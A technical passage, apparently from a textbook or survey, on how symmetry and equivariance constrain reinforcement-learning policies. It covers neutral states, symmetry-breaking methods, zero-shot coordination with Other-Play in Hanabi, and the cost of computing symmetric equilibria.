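The first step replaces s with gs, which is the same state, and the second is the definition of equivariance. The agent therefore makes the moves a and ga equally often, whatever it has learned. Abreu and colleagues call a state that g leaves unchanged neutral.

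### Two goals and one steering angle

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor, with identical goals three cells to its left and three cells to its right. The left-right mirror leaves this state unchanged, so an equivariant policy has to go left or right with equal probability. This does no harm if the policy picks one of the two at random. After one step the agent is nearer to one goal, so the state is no longer symmetric and the agent can walk straight to that goal. It always arrives in three moves, the fewest possible.

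Now suppose the agent is a car with an obstacle straight ahead, and its policy outputs a single steering angle θ. Steering 25° to either side would clear the obstacle. Mirroring turns θ into −θ, and a neutral state is its own mirror image, so a symmetric policy must satisfy θ = −θ there. This means θ = 0, and the car drives into the obstacle.

Abreu and colleagues describe the same problem for a humanoid robot that stands upright and has to take its first step. If its policy is symmetric, it can't lift its left foot, because the policy would also have to lift the right foot in the same state. It could jump with both legs, but it would land in another neutral state. They conclude that a symmetric policy can never leave the neutral states unless something in the environment pushes the robot out. This is true if the policy always responds to a state in the same way, but not if it chooses at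 random. The problem also affects states close to a neutral one, because a network's output changes gradually with its input, so a car one centimetre off the centre line gets a steering angle close to zero.

Random choice helps only if the policy can represent a suitable probability distribution. Policies for continuous actions usually output one average angle and add bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise around it. In a neutral state, equivariance forces that average to be 0. If the obstacle blocks every angle within 20° and the noise has a standard deviation of 10°, the car still hits it about 95% of the time. A policy with two narrow peaks, at 25° left and 25° right, is just as symmetric and almost never hits it. The problem here is therefore the limited range of distributions the policy can represent, which equivariance only makes visible.

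An ordinary network can make the same mistake when it learns by imitation. If half the demonstrations steer 25° left and half steer 25° right, the average squared error of an angle θ is θ² + 625, which is smallest at 0, straight ahead. *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) tested this with a robot pushing a block past an obstacle, using 100 demonstrations split evenly between the two sides. The policy trained with squared error pushed the block into the obstacle. In *LeWAM* (2026), the demonstrations used two doors equally, and the failure was milder. The network trained with squared error mostly chose the lower door but sometimes hit a wall. A version that sampled its movements from a learned distribution used both doors.

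Reinforcement learning can also have this problem. In *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yang and Chen (2026) placed an agent midway between symmetrically arranged goals. PPO with a Gaussian policy barely moved, which they attribute to the pushes towards opposite goals cancelling out. They also tested a diffusion policy, which forms each action by removing noise step by step, so its action distribution can have several peaks. From the centre of the map, the diffusion policy scored −11.94 and the Gaussian policy −41.80. From two other balanced starting points, the scores were 1.82 against −16.47, and 1.49 against −6.47. Liu, Yang and Chen expect the diffusion policy to have a smaller advantage on tasks where only one action is best.

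### Ways out of a neutral state

A designer can keep the symmetry and still let the agent commit to a side by adding random noise as an input. Suppose the car's network receives an extra number n, drawn at random and equally likely to be positive or negative, and n changes sign whenever the scene is mirrored. The rule "steer 25° to the left if n is positive and 25° to the right if it is negative" is then exactly equivariant, and it never steers straight ahead. *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (2025) draws on theory by Hannah Lawrence and colleagues to argue that such a network keeps the usual generalisation advantages of equivariance, provided it is equivariant when the scene and the extra input are transformed together. In *ODE Policy*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar method for robots whose network outputs a change to the commanded movement.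 They add a randomly sampled offset to that change, and their two-armed robot used both possible ways to divide a task between its arms.

Small amounts of noise at every step can also be enough. Suppose a car at sideways distance x from the centre line moves another ½x outwards at each step, plus a little noise. This rule is mirror-symmetric. Without noise, a car exactly on the line would stay there, but a deviation of 1 cm grows to 58 cm in ten steps. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026) constructs a similar example, where 128 runs start from one point and some pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, although every step uses ordinary Gaussian noise. The rule was designed by hand, so we can't tell from this example whether training would find it.

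Memory helps when the agent can't see that its first step has broken the symmetry. Suppose the agent in the corridor sees only the cell it stands in, and all cells except the goals look the same. An agent that flips a coin at each step needs nine moves on average to reach a goal, while one that remembers its last move and repeats it needs three.

Su and colleagues give their walking robots a clock signal, which the mirror shifts by half a step cycle. A robot standing with its feet level is then no longer in a neutral state, because the clock indicates which leg should move. Abreu and colleagues instead stop enforcing the symmetry in a region around the neutral states. Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, treat the general case. An equivariant network can't produce an output less symmetric than its input, so they leave the network unchanged and give it an additional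 input that breaks the symmetry. They take this input from a set derived from the symmetries of the original input and the desired output.

The right remedy depends on why the situation looks symmetric. Lawrence, Xie and Smidt, in their part of *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023), distinguish the view that the network lacks information that would determine the answer from the view that all the less symmetric answers are equally valid. If the car's camera can't see a ditch to the left of the obstacle, choosing a side at random puts the car in the ditch half the time, so the car needs a better sensor.

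### Equally good moves that no symmetry connects

In Charniak's room a neutral state never puts the agent at a disadvantage, since it chooses among four moves and can split its probability evenly. Yet his trained policies rarely split it evenly when two moves were equally good. Charniak defined the imbalance as the average difference between the probabilities of the two moves over all such positions on the agent's path. It is 0 if the moves are always equally likely and 1 if the policy always puts all its probability on one of them. If every split were equally likely, it would be 0.5.

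He then added a term to the training objective to encourage more even choices. It penalises the policy's highest probability, with a weight that starts at 0.25 and shrinks by 1% each round. (He calls it an entropy term, entropy being a measure of how spread out the probabilities are.)

| Training games | Imbalance, symmetry built in | Imbalance, entropy term added | Moves above the minimum, symmetry built in | Moves above the minimum, entropy term added |
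|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 1.06 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 1.05 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 1.49 | 3.39 |

An imbalance of 0.81 means that if the two good moves share all the probability, one gets about 90% and the other 10%. The entropy term lowered the imbalance only to between 0.54 and 0.67, still no better than random splits would give. The term raised completion by three to five percentage points where it wasn't already 100%, but the agent's routes became longer in four of the five rows.

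An agent with all eight symmetries built in can still strongly prefer one of two equally good moves. Weight tying makes two moves equally likely only if some transformation swaps them and leaves the scene unchanged. With the agent at (2, 5) and the goal at (4, 4), left and down are equally good, but every transformation except doing nothing changes the scene, so the agent may prefer down. The tied weights then guarantee that it prefers down to right just as strongly in the mirrored room. A rule such as "cover the longer distance first" respects all eight symmetries and here puts all the probability on one move.

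Two moves are equally good whenever the goal is in a different row and a different column from the agent, which is true of 400 of the 600 states. The constraint applies only in the 40 of these where the agent and the goal lie on the same diagonal of the room, because a reflection then swaps the two good moves and leaves the scene unchanged. In the other 360, the policy can split the probability between the two moves in any proportion.

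REINFORCE has no tendency to choose an even split in a symmetric situation. Suppose left and down each have a probability of 0.5 and both lead to the same positive return, scaled so that η · G = 1. If the agent happens to go left, the logit of left rises by 0.5 and that of down falls by 0.5, so the probability of left jumps to 0.73. If it goes down, the opposite happens. The two changes cancel on average, so nothing pushes the policy back to an even split, and chance moves it to one side. Charniak suspects the cause is related to successive training samples not being independent, but he didn't test this. He also tried methods that estimate the value of each state and found the same imbalance. That makes sense, because once the estimates are accurate, both moves give a signal of zero and an early preference remains.

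The lopsidedness doesn't lower the return in the training games, but the agent sees fewer states there and so meets more unfamiliar ones in the test. This is why Charniak wanted even choices. He regards the problem as unsolved.

### Two agents and two shops

A coin flip is enough when one agent just has to pick an option, but not when two agents' choices have to fit together. In an example from Zinkevich and Balch, two agents each choose one of two shops, and together they earn 10 if they go to different shops and 5 if they go to the same one.

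If both follow the same deterministic policy, they always end up in the same shop and earn 5. If each goes to the first shop with probability p, independently of the other, they choose different shops with probability 2p(1 − p), so they earn 5 + 10p(1 − p) on average. The best p is one half, which gives 7.5. To earn 10 every time, they need different roles.

The theorem that a symmetric task has a symmetric optimal policy doesn't apply here because it assumes a single decision-maker. One controller in charge of both agents could flip a coin to decide which of them goes to which shop. This policy is symmetric and always earns 10, but two agents that each flip their own coin can't reproduce it. In *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang and Lawry (2026) rule out shared random signals because such signals allow joint behaviour that independent choices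 can't produce. A shared coin alone wouldn't help two identical agents, because both would see the same result and go to the same shop. They would also need something that tells them apart, such as a number painted on each robot.

If the agents visit the shops every day and can see each other, they can use memory to settle on different shops. They flip coins until they choose differently, and then each keeps going to its own shop. On average this wastes one day, for a total loss of 5.

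### Conventions that strangers don't share

Agents that train together usually find a division of roles by themselves. In self-play, the standard method, one learning algorithm controls every player and improves the team as a whole. Training can settle on any of several equally good conventions, and a second run may settle on a different one. If it does, agents from the two runs fail when paired with each other, even though each plays perfectly with its own partner.

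Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9. A team trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1. When agents from different teams are paired, they match on average one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 by both pulling the tenth lever, the only one that strangers can tell apart from the rest.

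Other-Play, their method, trains for this by pairing the agent with a scrambled version of its partner. It maximises the average over all symmetries g of

J(π₁, gπ₂)

where J is the team's expected return and gπ₂ is the partner's policy with its states and actions relabelled by g. In practice, each agent sees its own randomly relabelled copy of the game in every episode. Relabelling the game in the same way for both, as ordinary symmetry augmentation would, changes nothing, because J(gπ₁, gπ₂) = J(π₁, π₂) for any symmetry. With different relabellings, an agent that insists on lever 3 finds its partner at a random one of the nine, and so it learns to pull the lever that pays 0.9. Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the designer of the partner can't do better than to use it too.

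The method was tested on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players build a stack in rank order for each of five colours, scoring at most 25 points, and can give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank. Renaming the colours leaves the game unchanged, so there are 5! = 120 symmetries. Agents trained by self-play exploit these symmetries to invent private codes. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took it to mean "play your second card".

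Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method and paired them with one another. Their base method is SAD, and one variant also trains the agent to predict whether each of its own cards is playable.

| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
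| SAD with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely lowers scores with a familiar partner, but it doesn't remove every private code. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and renaming the colours doesn't change that code. Scores with strangers were highest for agents with the simplest networks and dropped as the networks grew.

Then 20 members of a board-game club each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. In games with the same deck, the Other-Play agent did better in 15 comparisons, tied in two and did worse in three. The test was small and the players were amateurs, but the gap is large.

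*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) builds the 120 colour changes into the network instead of relabelling the game during training. The method in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) doesn't require knowing the symmetries. It trains a ladder of agents, each of which learns to play well with the one below it, and gets competitive results by training all the levels at the same time. Hu and colleagues had tried such a ladder without success. The ladder also can't solve the lever game, because any lever worth 1 beats the one worth 0.9 when the partner pulls levers at random.

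### Symmetries of the best policies

Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Expected Return Symmetries* that strangers can also disagree about conventions that no true symmetry connects. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. If both choose 0, they get a reward of 1 immediately, and if both choose 1, they get the same reward one step later, with no discounting. Swapping 0 and 1 changes when the reward arrives, so it isn't a true symmetry. But the two conventions are equally good, and an agent that has adopted one can't coordinate with an agent that has adopted the other.

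They therefore define an expected return symmetry as a relabelling of actions and observations that turns every best policy for a team into another best policy. The definition covers only policies that keep some randomness in proportion to their action values, so that it also constrains what happens after mistakes. Every true symmetry qualifies, and so do some other relabellings, such as the swap in the example.

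An agent can learn these relabellings without being told the rules of the game. It first trains several teams by self-play and freezes them. Then it picks two actions to swap and trains a small network to relabel the observations so that the frozen teams score as highly as possible with the swapped actions and relabelled observations. It keeps the relabellings that best preserve the score and uses them for Other-Play. In Hanabi, each agent tried 64 random swaps and kept 11.

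With PPO as the base method, agents from separate runs scored 4.02 together on average. Other-Play raised this to 8.61 with all 120 colour changes and to 21.64 with the 11 learned relabellings. Scores with familiar partners stayed between 23.7 and 24.1. At least with PPO, the learned relabellings improved scores between agents from separate runs much more than the complete list of true symmetries did.

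The result in Overcooked V2, a cooking game in which the players have different information, is harder to interpret. The learned relabellings raised the score with strangers from 6.74 to 15.8 but cut the score with familiar partners from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores therefore narrowed mostly because the agents got worse with familiar partners. The test also covered only one kitchen layout.

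Muglich and colleagues note that the quality of the learned relabellings depends heavily on the teams used to find them, and that some games have no relabelling that helps. Suppose two agents each pull one of two levers, see what the other did, and then pull again. If they mismatch the first time, one has to stay and the other has to switch, but they have no way to settle who does which. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) calculates that if a match earns 1 and a mismatch loses 1, agents that respect all the symmetries, including the swap of the two players, earn at most ½ over the two rounds. With fixed roles they would earn 1. If there were a third lever, both agents could match after a mismatch by pulling the one that neither had pulled.

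An expected return symmetry is also a poor basis for symmetry augmentation. Wang and Lawry prove that a relabelling can preserve the set of best policies without preserving the values of other policies. An agent follows those other policies for most of its training, and a relabelled copy of its experience could contain rewards that the game would never give.

### When a symmetric solution is hard to find

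Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, study how much computation it takes to find a symmetric equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing only its own strategy. One of their examples resembles the lever game. Two players each pick a colour, and they score 10 points if both pick red, 12 if both pick the same one of three other colours, and nothing if they don't match. Players who can't tell those three apart average 4 points by picking among them at random, so red is the best choice that respects the symmetry.

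In a game where all players share the same payoff, the best plan is easy to find if it doesn't have to respect the game's symmetries, because one can look for the largest number in the payoff table. Finding an equilibrium that does respect them is in general as hard as the problems that gradient descent solves. When the players' interests differ, it is as hard as finding an equilibrium of any kind. Nobody knows a fast method that works in every case for either problem. Finding the symmetries themselves is as hard as finding those of a network of points and lines, which Narayanamurthy and Ravindran had already shown for single-agent tasks. Tewolde and colleagues give fast methods for finding symmetric equilibria in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, and in games with so many known symmetries that only a few orbits of actions remain.

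They also warn that a symmetric solution can be better or worse for the players than an asymmetric one. Without red in the colour game, respecting the symmetry limits the players to 4 points instead of 12. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who swerves alone loses 1, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1, and each loses 10 in a crash. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time and loses 0.1 on average. (The paper prints this as a gain of 0.1.) If each driver instead plays for the asymmetric equilibrium it prefers, both go straight and crash.

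Repeated play removes much of the difficulty, as it did with the shops. In the colour game, each player starts by picking one of the three 12-point colours at random, and both keep their colour if they match. If they don't, each either keeps its own colour or switches to the other's, with equal probability. After each mismatch they have an even chance of matching in the next round, and once they match, they earn 12 every round.

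Agents sometimes have to play symmetrically. Tewolde and colleagues mention self-driving cars that run the same software. If two such cars meet at a single-lane bridge and each sees exactly what the other sees, a fixed rule makes both wait or both go. Drawing random numbers from the same seed would also make their actions match. Each car needs its own source of randomness and a memory of what just happened, or a rule based on something that differs between them, such as which car is travelling north.
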